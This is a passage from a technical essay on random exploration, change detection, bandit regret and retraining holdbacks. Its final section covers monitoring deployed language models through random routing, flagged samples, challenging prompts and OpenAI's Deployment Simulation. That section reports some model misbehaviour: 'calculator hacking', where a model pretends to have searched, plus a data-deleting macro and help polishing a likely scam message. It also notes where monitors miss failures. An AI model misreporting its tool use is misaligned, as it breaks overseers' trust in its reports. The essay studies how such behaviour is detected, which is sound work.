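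An operator could also choose a few dates in advance and test only on those dates. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends strict control of test dates in clinical trials, but *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) describes such restrictions as typically infeasible for online experiments.

### Changes that begin at an unknown time

The betting test works best if the change was there from the start. If the shop's rate falls after a year of normal sales, the old data dilute the new. CUSUM, a method from the 1950s, avoids this by keeping a running score that never drops below zero. Each visit without a purchase raises the score by ln(0.955/0.95), or 0.0052, and each purchase lowers it by ln(0.05/0.045), or 0.105, stopping at zero. While the true rate is 5%, the score keeps falling back towards zero. At 4.5% it tends to climb, and the shop raises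 an alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) defines two measures for judging such a detector. The *average run length* is the expected time to a false alarm when nothing changes, and the *detection delay* is the expected time from a change to the alarm. Raising the alarm threshold increases both.

Suppose the shop randomizes 1% of its 100,000 daily visits, or 1,000 a day, and accepts one false alarm a year on average. By a standard approximation, the threshold is then about 4.7 and the average delay about 13 days. If the shop accepts only one false alarm in ten years, the delay rises to 22 days, because it grows roughly with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. With one false alarm a year, a 0.1% stream takes about 62 days and a 5% stream about four. Larger changes show up sooner, and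 the 1% stream would detect a fall to 4% in about five days.

These figures assume a fixed reference rate of 5%. Some detectors instead compare a moving window of the latest data with a moving window of slightly older data. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) notes that such a detector may miss a change once both windows have moved past it. An operator can avoid this by keeping data from an early period of the stream as a permanent reference.

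False alarms also add up across metrics. An operator who tracks 50 metrics, each with one false alarm a year, gets almost one a week. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) warns that a detector that is effective on one stream may not work well when applied unchanged to each of many. If the shop allowed each of 50 metrics one false alarm in 50 years, the total would return to about one a year, but the delay in detecting a fall to 4.5% would rise to about 28 days.

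The guarantees also depend on how the data are generated. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) tested two detectors with guaranteed average run lengths on data from models that adapt during use and monitor themselves. Both detectors raised false alarms in all 405 runs without a real shift, even at the strictest threshold. The guarantee requires the evidence to behave like draws in random order until something changes, which it did not do in these systems. A random stream comes closer to meeting this requirement because the model's updates don't affect which cases enter it.

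A correct alarm doesn't always mean developers should retrain. In *What Changed?* (2026), detectors that monitored a model's errors raised alarms when only the mix of cases had changed, and retraining was the wrong response. Two of the detectors, DDM and EDDM, also gave false alarms on unchanging data at every setting tried. A betting test gave none but took 20% longer to detect drift.

### Rare failures

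If one request in 100,000 leads to a serious failure, a random sample of 100,000 contains one such case on average. But the chance that it contains none is (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 37%. The operator needs about 300,000 requests for a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. If a sample of that size contains none, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000. To notice that the rate has doubled, the operator needs roughly a million requests.

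More traffic fills the sample faster but doesn't reduce the number of failures that occur before the sample contains one. By the time a 1% stream contains an average of one failure, the whole product has had about 100, and by the time the stream has a 95% chance of containing one, about 300. Samples that people grade by hand are often much smaller than 1%. If one request in 100,000 fails, a team that grades 1,000 requests a day needs 300 days to grade the 300,000 required for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If the product handles 10 million requests a day, about 30,000 failures occur in that time.

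If graders wrongly flag one harmless request in 1,000, the sample will contain about 100 false flags for every real failure, and someone has to check every flag.

To discover severe, rare harms, an operator should therefore look where they are likely, for example by following up complaints and testing dangerous requests before release, rather than rely on a random stream. These searches don't measure how often the harm occurs in ordinary use. A random sample can at least put an upper limit on that rate, but a limit of one in 100,000 is not much reassurance if even one case would be unacceptable.

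### The best size for a retraining holdback

To retrain a medical risk score, developers need records of patients whom the score has not affected, because successful treatment hides the risk of the others. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider a population of N people, of whom developers hold back n. The total cost is

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

k₁ is the average cost for a person whose doctor has no score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a person whose doctor uses a score trained on n held-back people. Holding back more people improves the score but leaves more people without it. A single best number to hold back exists if k₁ doesn't depend on n and k₂ starts above k₁, keeps falling at a diminishing rate, and ends below k₁.

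The best size grows more slowly than the population. Suppose that going without a score costs c more per person than having a perfect one, and that the errors of a score trained on n people cost everyone else a/√n. If n is small compared with N, the extra cost is about

cn + aN/√n

The sum of the two terms is lowest where c = aN / (2n^(3/2)), so the best holdback size is n = (aN/(2c))^(2/3). This size grows as N^(2/3), and so do both terms. A population 1,000 times as large therefore needs a holdback 100 times as large, and the share of people held back falls to a tenth of what it was.

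Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove growth of N^(2/3) under different conditions. They assume that the score's expected squared error falls as 1/n and that the extra cost is proportional to the squared error. If the time between updates is fixed, the best holdback then grows only as √N. But risks drift between updates, and the cost of that drift is proportional to N, so developers have to update more often as N grows. If they update every δ years, the extra cost per year is, apart from constants and minor terms,

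n/δ + N/n + Nδ

The three terms are the losses from the holdbacks, training error and drift. If n grows as N^(1/3) and δ shrinks as N^(−1/3), each term grows as N^(2/3). The theorem also requires that the risk for any type of patient changes at a limited speed, that patients arrive at a steady average rate, and that developers draw each holdback from a short period just before the update.

Under similar assumptions, and if drift isn't negligible, the cost of never updating grows at least in proportion to N. So does the cost of retraining on patients whose treatment the score has influenced. In a large enough population, the holdback therefore costs less than either.

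Developers may not be able to update as often as the theorem requires. The paper notes that the European Union treats each update of a risk model as a new score that needs approval. If the interval between updates is fixed, drift makes the holdback's cost grow in proportion to N too. But if the interval is short enough, then as N grows, that cost approaches the cost of an ideal method that could observe outcomes without the score and hold nobody back.

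### The pre-eclampsia calculation

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply the cost formula to ASPRE, the pre-eclampsia score, in a region of five million people with 80,000 pregnancies a year. The cost is the number of pre-eclampsia cases. Developers refit the score every five years, so N is 400,000. Doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women with the highest assessed risk, which cuts their risk by 63%. If doctors follow existing guidelines without the score, about 2.35% of women develop pre-eclampsia.

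The original patient records are not public, so the team estimated the benefit of more training data from simulated ones. *ASPRE example*, a worked calculation from the same project, gives the fitted curve as

k₂(n) = 0.347 × n^(−0.889) + 0.02025

The total cost is lowest at 10,271 women, with a 90% confidence interval of 8,103 to 12,438. The paper's own estimates are 12,684 and 13,313, the second by a different method. Its abstract recommends about 10,000 women and its main text about 12,000. The fitted curve shows that the choice makes little difference.

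| Women held back | Expected cases in five years |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,404 |
| 5,000 | 8,189 |
| 10,271 | 8,172 |
| 20,000 | 8,187 |
| 40,000 | 8,243 |

Any holdback size between 5,000 and 20,000 comes within 17 cases of the minimum. A holdback a tenth of the optimal size adds 232 cases, while one four times the optimal size adds 71.

The best size depends more on the population and the score's advantage over the guidelines than on the learning curve. In a region with a tenth of the population, the same formula gives about 3,000 women, which is 7.6% of pregnancies instead of 2.6%. If the score's advantage were half as large, the best size would rise to about 14,800, because going without the score would do less harm. An advantage that small is quite possible, since the estimate is about 0.33 percentage points and the paper puts the standard error of the risk without the score at up to 0.16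 points. If the training error were the same at 1,000 women but then fell only as 1/√n, the best size would be about 13,000.

The formula also assumes that doctors treat held-back women as they would if the score did not exist, but doctors who have used the score for years may have learned which women it rates as high-risk. The formula measures harm only by the number of pre-eclampsia cases, leaving out their severity and the risks of aspirin.

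Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend holding women back late in the five-year period, so that the data are recent. If all 10,271 came from the final year, about one in eight women pregnant that year would go without the score.

The calculation gives the best holdout size for an update but doesn't show that the score needs updating. Holding back 10,271 women leads to about 33 extra cases among them. With an updated score, the risk for everyone else is 2.035%. The update prevents more cases than the holdout adds if drift would otherwise raise the average risk under the old score above 2.043%.

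A rise that small is practically impossible to detect by counting cases. The formula for detecting a change gives a required sample of more than 20 million women, or nearly 300 years of the region's pregnancies. The holdback group would be large enough to reliably detect only changes of at least about 0.4 percentage points in the overall risk. Comparing each woman's predicted risk with her outcome may be a more sensitive test, but the group would contain only about 240 cases. Developers who wait for an alarm before updating such a score could therefore wait far too long, so updating it on a fixed schedule is safer.

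## What bandit theory says about the price

An adaptive algorithm can find the best action while giving a worse one to far fewer requests than a permanent random stream does. Bandit theory, the mathematics of choosing among options while learning about them, gives a way to calculate the loss from using the random stream and what the operator gets in return.

### Regret in an unchanging world

The *multi-armed bandit* problem takes its name from a row of slot machines. In each round a player picks one of K options and sees only that option's reward. If option i is worse than the best by Δᵢ and the player picks it Nᵢ times in T rounds, the expected reward lost is

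regret = Σ Δᵢ × E[Nᵢ]

Suppose a shop has 100,000 visits a day and two page designs. Design A leads to a purchase on 6% of visits and design B on 5%, so showing B instead of A loses an average of 0.01 purchases per visit. If the shop shows a random design on 1% of visits, B gets 0.5% of all visits, or 182,500 a year. The shop then loses an average of 1,825 purchases a year for as long as the stream runs, so its regret grows linearly with T.

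An adaptive algorithm needs to show B only until it has enough evidence against it. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, credit Lai and Robbins with the classic result from 1985. Regret can grow as slowly as log T, and no algorithm that does well on every problem of this kind can do better. The best algorithm shows B about ln(T)/D times, where D measures the evidence that one visit to B provides, on average, that B is not as good as A:

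D = 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.06) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.94) ≈ 0.00094

The logarithm arises because wrongly rejecting an option could reduce the reward in up to T rounds. The algorithm therefore has to keep the chance of that mistake to about 1/T, which takes evidence of about ln T.

| Period | Purchases lost with a permanent 1% random share | Purchases lost with the best adaptive algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1,825 | 186 |
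| Ten years | 18,250 | 210 |

The middle column is for a shop that already knows A is better and shows it on the other 99% of visits. Even so, the adaptive algorithm loses about a tenth as much in the first year and almost nothing after that.

### Why the efficient algorithm is fragile

The adaptive algorithm saves money by almost never showing B again. In years two through ten, it shows B to about 2,500 visitors, fewer than one a day.

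Suppose that B's purchase rate rises to 7% at the end of the first year, perhaps because many customers have bought phones on which it works better. The shop now loses 1,000 purchases a day by showing A. It needs about 930 new visits to B to detect the change, by the earlier formula for a known rate. The 1% stream collects them in two days. The adaptive algorithm takes about 17 months, unless an early run of purchases leads it to show B more often. If the change comes after ten years, the algorithm takes 14 years. The shop loses 30,000 purchases in one month of delay, 18 times what the algorithm saved in its first year.

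Garivier and Moulines proved that every algorithm faces some version of this problem. Let R be an algorithm's regret over T rounds if nothing changes. Now let one inferior option become the best for a single stretch of time that begins at random. Apart from extreme cases, the algorithm's regret is then at least

C × T / R

The constant C is larger when the option was far behind before the change or is far ahead after it, and smaller when the change is easy to recognize. An algorithm whose regret is of order log T when nothing changes therefore has regret of at least order T/log T when the change occurs.

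The proof cuts the T rounds into M equal blocks and makes B the best option in one of them, chosen at random. If the algorithm would have shown B a total of N times without this change, it would have shown it N/M times in an average block. When N/M is too small to reveal the change, the algorithm chooses almost as it would have if B had stayed the same, and misses the better reward for most of the block. Recognizing the change takes about 1/D′ showings of B, where D′ is the evidence per showing that B has changed, so a block can last about T/(D′N) rounds. Lower regret means a smaller N and therefore a longer block.

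For the shop, 1/D′ is about 295 visits and N is about 18,600, so the block lasts nearly six days. That is far less than 17 months because the bound also covers algorithms that spread their visits to B evenly over the year. Ordinary algorithms make most of those visits early, so they are more exposed to a late change than the bound implies.

The bound also implies that any algorithm has regret of at least √(CT) in at least one of the two worlds, because the two regrets multiply to at least CT.

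Old data on the option in use can also hide a change. Garivier and Moulines simulated three options over 10,000 rounds. The first succeeded 50% of the time throughout. The third succeeded 40% of the time, except from round 3,000 to round 5,000, when it succeeded 90% of the time. UCB1 detected the improvement quickly because it had tried the third option so rarely that its estimate was still uncertain. But after the fall, it was very slow to return to the first option. It had about 2,000 rounds of data at 90%, so the average would have taken another 8,000 rounds at 40% to fall to 50%, and only 5,000 rounds were left.

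Random visits to the first option would not have fixed this, because the outdated estimate was for the third. Garivier and Moulines therefore test versions of UCB that discount old results or drop them after a fixed number of rounds, called the window. This also makes the algorithm recheck rejected options, since an option with no recent results gets a large bonus again. If the number of changes is fixed and the window is tuned to it, regret is of order √(T log T), which is close to the lower bound.

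### The best rate of forced exploration

An operator can instead force the algorithm to show B on a fixed share a of visits. Over T visits this costs ΔaT, where Δ is B's disadvantage. If B becomes better than A by δ and the shop needs n visits to notice, the wait is n/a visits and costs δn/a. With U changes in the period, the total is

cost = ΔaT + Uδn/a

The first term rises with a and the second falls. The sum is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

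a = √(Uδn / (ΔT)) and cost = 2√(UΔδnT)

For the shop, Δ and δ are both 0.01, n is 930, and T is 36.5 million visits a year. If B changes once a year, the best value of a is 0.5%, which is what B gets from a 1% stream split evenly between the designs.

| Share of visits forced to B | Lost by showing B before the change | Lost while the change goes unnoticed | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
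| 0.05% | 183 | 18,600 | 18,783 |
| 0.5% | 1,825 | 1,860 | 3,685 |
| 5% | 18,250 | 186 | 18,436 |

The operator doesn't have to get the share exactly right. A share twice or half the best size increases the loss by only 25%, but one ten times too large or too small makes the loss about five times as high.

For a fixed number of changes, the loss grows as √T, more slowly than the N^(2/3) growth for retraining holdbacks under drift. But the longer a real product runs, the more changes it goes through. If B changes about once a year, U grows in proportion to T, the best share stays at 0.5%, and the product loses 3,685 purchases every year. Garivier and Moulines likewise get regret bounds that are linear in T when changes keep coming at a steady rate. A permanent random stream also has a loss linear in T, which looks wasteful if nothing changes but is the right order of growth when changes keep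 coming.

The loss grows with the number of options. With 19 inferior designs, any of which might change during the year, the best share is about 0.12% for each design, or 2.2% in total, and the loss rises to about 16,000 purchases.

### Algorithms that restart after a change

The calculation above requires an estimate of how often changes happen. Newer algorithms don't need this estimate because they detect changes and restart when they find one. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines any ordinary bandit algorithm with a change detector and a schedule of forced exploration. With two designs and an exploration rate of 1%, the system shows each design once, lets the bandit choose for 198 visits, and repeats.

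The detector uses only the forced visits. For each design, it splits the sequence of results at every possible point and compares the averages before and after. If the difference at any split is too large to be chance, the system discards everything it has learned and restarts the bandit. An operator could draw the forced visits at random, which would give each one a known propensity.

In tests on nine kinds of bandit problem, this method consistently had lower regret than the alternatives, including some that were given the amount of change in the environment in advance. Its guarantee holds only if changes are large enough to detect and far enough apart for the detector to collect data between them. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) describes a related method for options that can change even when they aren't picked. This method explores less and less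 until an alarm resets the schedule. For K options and M stationary periods, the paper proves regret of order √(KMT log T), which is the square-root growth derived above with an extra logarithmic factor.

Some changes need no forced exploration. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) notes that regret can stay logarithmic when all options change at once, because the change then shows up in the results of the option in use. Many shocks in online products probably work this way, as Kim's data suggest. But a shock that moves every option equally doesn't alter which one is best. Only a change confined to a rejected option can make the policy wrong without affecting its results.

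Rechecking every item in a large catalogue takes many trials, so large systems need a shortcut. In Kuaishou's two-week experiment, each random video appeared only about 156 times on average. Gerogiannis and colleagues show that when rewards are a linear function of d features, checking d suitably different options is enough to detect a change. If 50 numbers described each video, the company could monitor 50 such videos instead of thousands, as long as the linear model still held after the change.

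### Low regret or accurate estimates

A shop may also want to know how much better A is than B, for example to decide whether a redesign was worth its cost. An algorithm that rarely shows B can't estimate the difference precisely.

| How the shop assigns visits for a year | Purchases lost | Standard error of B's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best adaptive algorithm | 186 | 0.16 points |
| 1% random share | 1,825 | 0.05 points |
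| Even split | 182,500 | 0.005 points |

Each step down the table that costs 100 times as much makes the error ten times smaller. Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, proved that no method can escape this exchange rate in general. Let e be the expected error in the estimated difference between two options after n rounds, and R the regret. For every combination of algorithm and estimator, there is some problem on which

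e × √R ≥ constant

where the constant doesn't depend on n. The proof in Simchi-Levi and Wang's online appendix compares two worlds in which the worse option differs slightly in quality. An algorithm with low regret picks that option so rarely that its data look almost the same in both worlds. Whatever estimate it reports must then be wrong in at least one of them by about half the difference.

A method is *Pareto optimal* if no other method does at least as well on both regret and error and better on one. The comparison ignores constant and logarithmic factors. Simchi-Levi and Wang give a family of such methods. The algorithm first identifies the worse option, then keeps showing it with a probability that shrinks as t^(−α), where t is the number of rounds so far. Regret then grows roughly as n^(1−α), and the error shrinks roughly as n^(−(1−α)/2). At α = 0, the algorithm keeps a permanent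 random share, so regret grows linearly and the error shrinks as 1/√n. At α = 1, regret is logarithmic, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the error shrinks.

Researchers have since found the same kind of trade-off in more complicated settings. The journal version of *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design* allows the baseline reward to vary arbitrarily over time, as long as the difference between options stays the same. Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Online Experimental Design With Estimation-Regret Trade-off Under Network Interference*, cover users who affect one another. Xie, Cao and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design*, study systems that choose several actions at once, such as a video platform that combines several interventions in one session. A platform that records the result of each action can estimate differences more accurately, at the same order of regret,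 than one that records only total watch time, so more detailed logging can replace some random exploration.

Low regret also makes the amount of data on each option hard to predict. Wang, Ye and Zhong (2026), in *Toward the Optimal Regret–Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits*, define *instability* S as the largest standard deviation, across independent runs, of the number of times an algorithm picks an option. Building on an earlier result by Chen and Lu, they prove that worst-case regret and worst-case instability satisfy

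R × S ≥ C × T^(3/2)

for any algorithm whose regret is not too close to the maximum. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is of order √(KT), and it forces S up to at least order T/√K. With two designs, S is then a fixed fraction of all visits, however long the shop runs the algorithm. If the designs are equally good, B might get a tenth of the visits in one run and nine-tenths in another, purely by luck.

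A team that plans to analyse the data later therefore can't know in advance whether it will have enough. But in a 1% random stream, the number of visits to B in a year has a mean of 182,500 and a standard deviation of about 430. The stream makes the sample size predictable, though it doesn't stabilize the choices on the other 99% of visits.

### Mixing a coin flip with a bandit

Liang and Bojinov (2024), in *An Experimental Design for Anytime-Valid Causal Inference on Multi-Armed Bandits*, propose a compromise called the Mixture Adaptive Design, or MAD. On visit t, the system flips a fair coin between the two designs with probability δₜ, and otherwise lets the bandit choose. The operator fixes the sequence δₜ in advance, so the coin flips are non-adaptive. If the bandit would choose B with probability p, B's propensity is

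δₜ/2 + (1 − δₜ) × p

This probability is never below δₜ/2, so every weight is at most 2/δₜ. Thompson sampling alone has no such minimum. Setting δₜ to 1 gives an ordinary A/B test, and a constant δₜ below 1 gives a random-action stream alongside a bandit.

Liang and Bojinov also let δₜ shrink towards zero. With any bandit, if δₜ shrinks more slowly than t^(−1/4), developers can check the estimated effect as often as they like and its confidence interval still narrows around the true average effect. The guarantee is *asymptotic*, so it becomes exact only as the sample grows.

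A shrinking share can take years to become small. At the limit of t^(−1/4), the shop would still flip the coin on 1.3% of visits after a year, and the share would take 2.7 years to fall to 1%. With a faster decline, the shop gives up less but is slower to notice a late change. The table counts only visits from the random share, except in the last row, which has no random share and counts the bandit's own exploration instead.

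| Random share on visit t | Purchases lost to it in the first year | Wait for 930 visits to B after one year | Wait after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,825 | 2 days | 2 days |
| t^(−1/4) | 3,130 | 1.4 days | 2.6 days |
| t^(−1/2) | 60 | 4 months | 1 year |
| None (best adaptive algorithm) | 0 | 17 months | 14 years |

The t^(−1/2) schedule suits a shop that expects changes only in the first weeks or plans to end the experiment soon. In a product that runs for years, it makes the shop less able to detect changes each year, although there's no reason to think that changes become rarer. The shop can prevent this by setting a minimum share or by resetting the schedule after an alarm.

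Even with valid intervals, developers using MAD can be slow to detect late drift, because MAD estimates the average effect over all visits so far. If A leads by one point for a year and B leads by one point from then on, that average doesn't reach zero until the end of the second year. To learn which design is better now, developers have to analyse recent visits separately, and the current random share determines how many of those visits are randomized.

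### Can varied users replace random exploration?

*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) makes the strongest theoretical case against random exploration. When a system tailors its choices to each user, a greedy policy, which always picks the option that looks best for that user, may still explore every option because users differ. Avoiding random exploration is especially attractive in medicine, where it may be unethical to give a patient anything but the treatment that looks best.

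Their theorem covers two options whose expected rewards are linear functions of a user's features X. It requires what they call *covariate diversity*. For some λ₀ > 0 and every direction u,

smallest eigenvalue of E[X Xᵀ × 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}] ≥ λ₀

The indicator 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} selects the users on one side of a plane through the origin. The condition requires the users on that side to vary in every feature, wherever the plane lies. A greedy policy's current estimates define such a plane, and the policy gives A to the users on one side and B to those on the other. Both options keep getting a varied set of users however wrong the estimates are, so the policy corrects its estimates over time. Under some further standard assumptions, its regret grows only as log T, like that of the best exploring algorithms.

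Suppose half of the shop's visitors are new (x = −1) and half are returning (x = +1), and each design's expected reward is a multiple of x. Unless the two estimated multiples are equal, one group gets A and the other gets B, so the shop learns about both. But this model assumes that any design that does well with returning visitors does equally badly with new ones. A realistic model also needs a constant term for each design's general quality, and adding one breaks the condition. If u puts all its weight on the constant, every user is on the same side of the plane. If a greedy policy estimates that B is worse for everyone, it will therefore never show B, as happened with article B on the news site.

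When the condition fails, or there are more than two options, the greedy policy still finds the best choices with some probability, but if it doesn't, its regret is linear. *A Note on Performance Limitations in Bandit Problems with Side Information* likewise proves, for a simple two-option problem, that the number of inferior choices can't stay bounded unless users are diverse enough.

Greedy policies often do well in practice. Bastani and colleagues cite a study by Bietti and colleagues of 524 public datasets, in which a greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400. This is good evidence that exploring algorithms often explore too much while they learn a fixed problem, but we can infer little from it about whether a greedy policy would detect that a rejected option had improved years later.

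A system that does satisfy the condition is better protected against such changes than an efficient bandit that ignores user features. Each option gets at least a fixed share of visits indefinitely, so new data on it keeps arriving, though the developers still have to discount old data. A shop whose designs each suit a sizeable group of its customers might come close to satisfying the condition, but a lender that turns down all applicants of one type doesn't.

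Developers can use their own logs to test whether each option is getting enough varied users. Bastani and colleagues' Greedy-First algorithm starts with a greedy policy and begins to explore only if this test fails. Even when the test passes, developers can't reweight a greedy policy's log to evaluate other policies.

### Using the bounds in practice

The bounds are most useful for showing what algorithms cannot do. No algorithm can have logarithmic regret in a stable environment and also promptly detect every change in an option it has rejected. Reliably halving the estimation error takes at least about four times the regret, whatever the algorithm.

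These results are a poor guide to how much a particular company will lose. Garivier and Moulines' bound concerns a change that makes a neglected option the best, and real changes may rarely do that. The theory also assumes that the system sees each reward immediately, whereas Pandora's listeners took more than a year to react fully to extra ads. Li, Rafferty and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery*, note that analyses of Pareto optimality usually describe very long experiments rather than experiments of a given length. They instead ask experimenters what each additional participant costs, then simulate which algorithm and length would suit them best.

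Constants that theorists ignore can determine whether a method works. MASTER, an earlier method for adding change detection to any bandit algorithm, takes its alarm thresholds from theory. Gerogiannis and colleagues report that, with these thresholds, MASTER does not detect changes in runs of any practical length. They also report that researchers recently found an error in the proof of its guarantee.

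The theory also shows that uniform exploration is an inefficient way to find the best option. Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, simulated an experiment with six options for a population of 100 million. A variant of Thompson sampling that concentrates on the strongest challengers finished much sooner than epsilon-greedy and with much less regret, because epsilon-greedy kept testing clearly inferior options. That testing is wasted for a one-time choice, but an operator who worries about drift has a reason to do some of it, because nobody would otherwise recheck those options.

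How much to give up for a random stream depends mainly on how often rejected options improve and by how much. The shop's 1% stream loses 18,250 purchases over ten years. If B improves to 7% once in that time, the stream makes up for that loss if it reveals the improvement 19 days sooner. If B only reaches 6.1%, the shop gains 100 purchases a day instead of 1,000, so the stream has to reveal the improvement about six months sooner. A shop that has never rechecked its rejected designs has no data for estimating how often they improve or by how much. Running a random stream, even temporarily, is the most direct way to start collecting that data.

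## Uniform traffic samples and fixed probes for language models

A shop can show a page design at random because every design on its list works. A language model doesn't choose from such a list but builds each answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so a uniformly random answer would be useless to the user, and developers would learn nothing from it about better answers.

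Most language models pick each token partly at random, and developers could log the probabilities as propensities. But these probabilities come from the model, so it almost never produces a good answer to which it wrongly assigns a low probability. The importance weights can also become very large, because an answer's weight multiplies the ratios of new to old probability for all its tokens. If a new model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the old model did, the answer's weight is 1.05^200, or about 17,000.

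Developers therefore randomize other things, such as which version of the model a user gets, which of several models answers a request, or which conversations they evaluate. Unlike the news site, they can also give an old conversation to a different model and grade its answer without showing it to anyone, which leaves out only the user's reaction.

### Random routes between models

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT gained a *router*, software that sends each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. According to the *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI keeps training the router on signals that include when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness.

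Choosing between two models is like choosing between two articles. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) treats it as a bandit problem in which the router receives the score and cost of only the model it picked. Suppose a router sends every tax question to the fast model and 20% of users have to rephrase, when only 5% would have to with the reasoning model. The log contains the 20% rate but no rate for the reasoning model, so the developers may conclude that tax questions are simply hard.

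A random-action stream works here without modification, because both models give usable answers. If the service gets 20,000 tax questions a day and picks the model by coin flip for 1% of them, each model gets about 100 of those. About 20 users rephrase their question after the fast model's answer and five after the reasoning model's, a gap of more than three standard errors. The developers could compare correctness by running both models on logged questions, but they need the random routes to learn how users react, for example whether people will put up with a longer wait.

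Feedback on models' answers is often scarce. Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, study a router that can get feedback on only m of T requests. If d features describe each prompt and there are K models, their algorithms achieve regret of order dT/√m with feedback on every model's answer, and dT√(K/m) with feedback only on the chosen model's answer, apart from logarithmic factors. With four models, the second bound is twice the first, and matching the first would take four times as much feedback. *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (2025) instead uses feedback from users who compare two models' answers to the same question.

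In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free and low-cost Go plans to its reasoning model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Without automatic routing, the requests that reach a service's stronger model come from people who chose it. They probably ask harder questions than other users, so directly comparing the two models' records would be misleading. Randomly routing a small share of requests would avoid this problem.

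### Samples chosen by flags and past failures

Developers can't read every conversation, so they often look where they expect trouble. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method in which a reasoning model searches for conversations where the user's mood got worse, then assesses whether ChatGPT caused this. Such conversations were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user lost data because ChatGPT had written a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows.

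Suppose a team flags the 10% of conversations in which the mood worsens, and 4% of these contain a violation, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall rate is then 2.2%. In 1,000 flagged conversations, the team would find about 40 violations, compared with about 22 in a uniform traffic sample of the same size. But if it treated the flagged conversations as typical, it would overestimate the overall rate by about 80%. The flagged conversations also contain only 18% of all violations.

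Flags are worst at finding failures that please the user. Sheahan describes a conversation in which ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The search found the conversation only because the message expressed distress, which the software wrongly attributed to the user. It would probably have missed a cheerful message, and Sheahan calls the catch fortunate.

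Developers also build tests from past failures. OpenAI's "challenging prompts" are real requests on which earlier models misbehaved. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report GPT-5.4's failure rates on these prompts and in ordinary ChatGPT traffic.

| Disallowed content | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures in ordinary traffic |
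|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 0.014% |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 0.011% |

Failure rates on the challenging prompts are about 1,200 times those in ordinary traffic for violence and about 60 times for sexual content, so no single correction would fix both. The challenging prompts also make violence look like the bigger problem, though failures involving sexual content are eight times as common in ordinary traffic. Changes between versions on these prompts can mislead too. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, failures involving non-violent crime fell from 7.7% to zero on the challenging prompts, but only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 answers in ordinary traffic.

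OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on such prompts don't represent average traffic. The prompts are still better than a uniform sample for studying failures. A thousand of the violence prompts produce 169 failures, while a uniform sample would need more than a million answers to produce as many.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

In June 2026, OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a five-step method that uses a uniform sample to forecast how often a new model will misbehave.

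1. The developers draw user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the current model. For each one they keep the *prefix*, meaning the conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next answer.
3. Auditing software searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For every listed kind, a grading model with fixed instructions counts the cases. The share of answers with that misbehaviour is the forecast.
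5. After release, the developers apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the results.

Because the method samples messages, a conversation with 50 user messages is 50 times as likely to supply a sampled prefix as a conversation with one. This weighting is right for estimating the failure rate per answer, but it does not give the share of users who encounter a failure.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. They registered these forecasts before the release. Afterwards they improved the simulation and revised the forecasts, before anyone on the team had looked at the real outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

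The comparison with challenging prompts covers nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases. In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the challenging prompts predicted seven. Three of the prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where neither the old model nor the new one failed any prompts. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the prompts nine times, so neither did much better than chance.

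The simulation can also reveal problems that nobody had listed in advance. GPT-5.1 introduced *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The audit of simulated conversations would have found this before release. The team knew of no other new kind of misaligned behaviour in the traffic it studied, so this is limited evidence that the audit would find future ones. Like any random sample, the simulation misses very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages.

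### Where the forecasts failed

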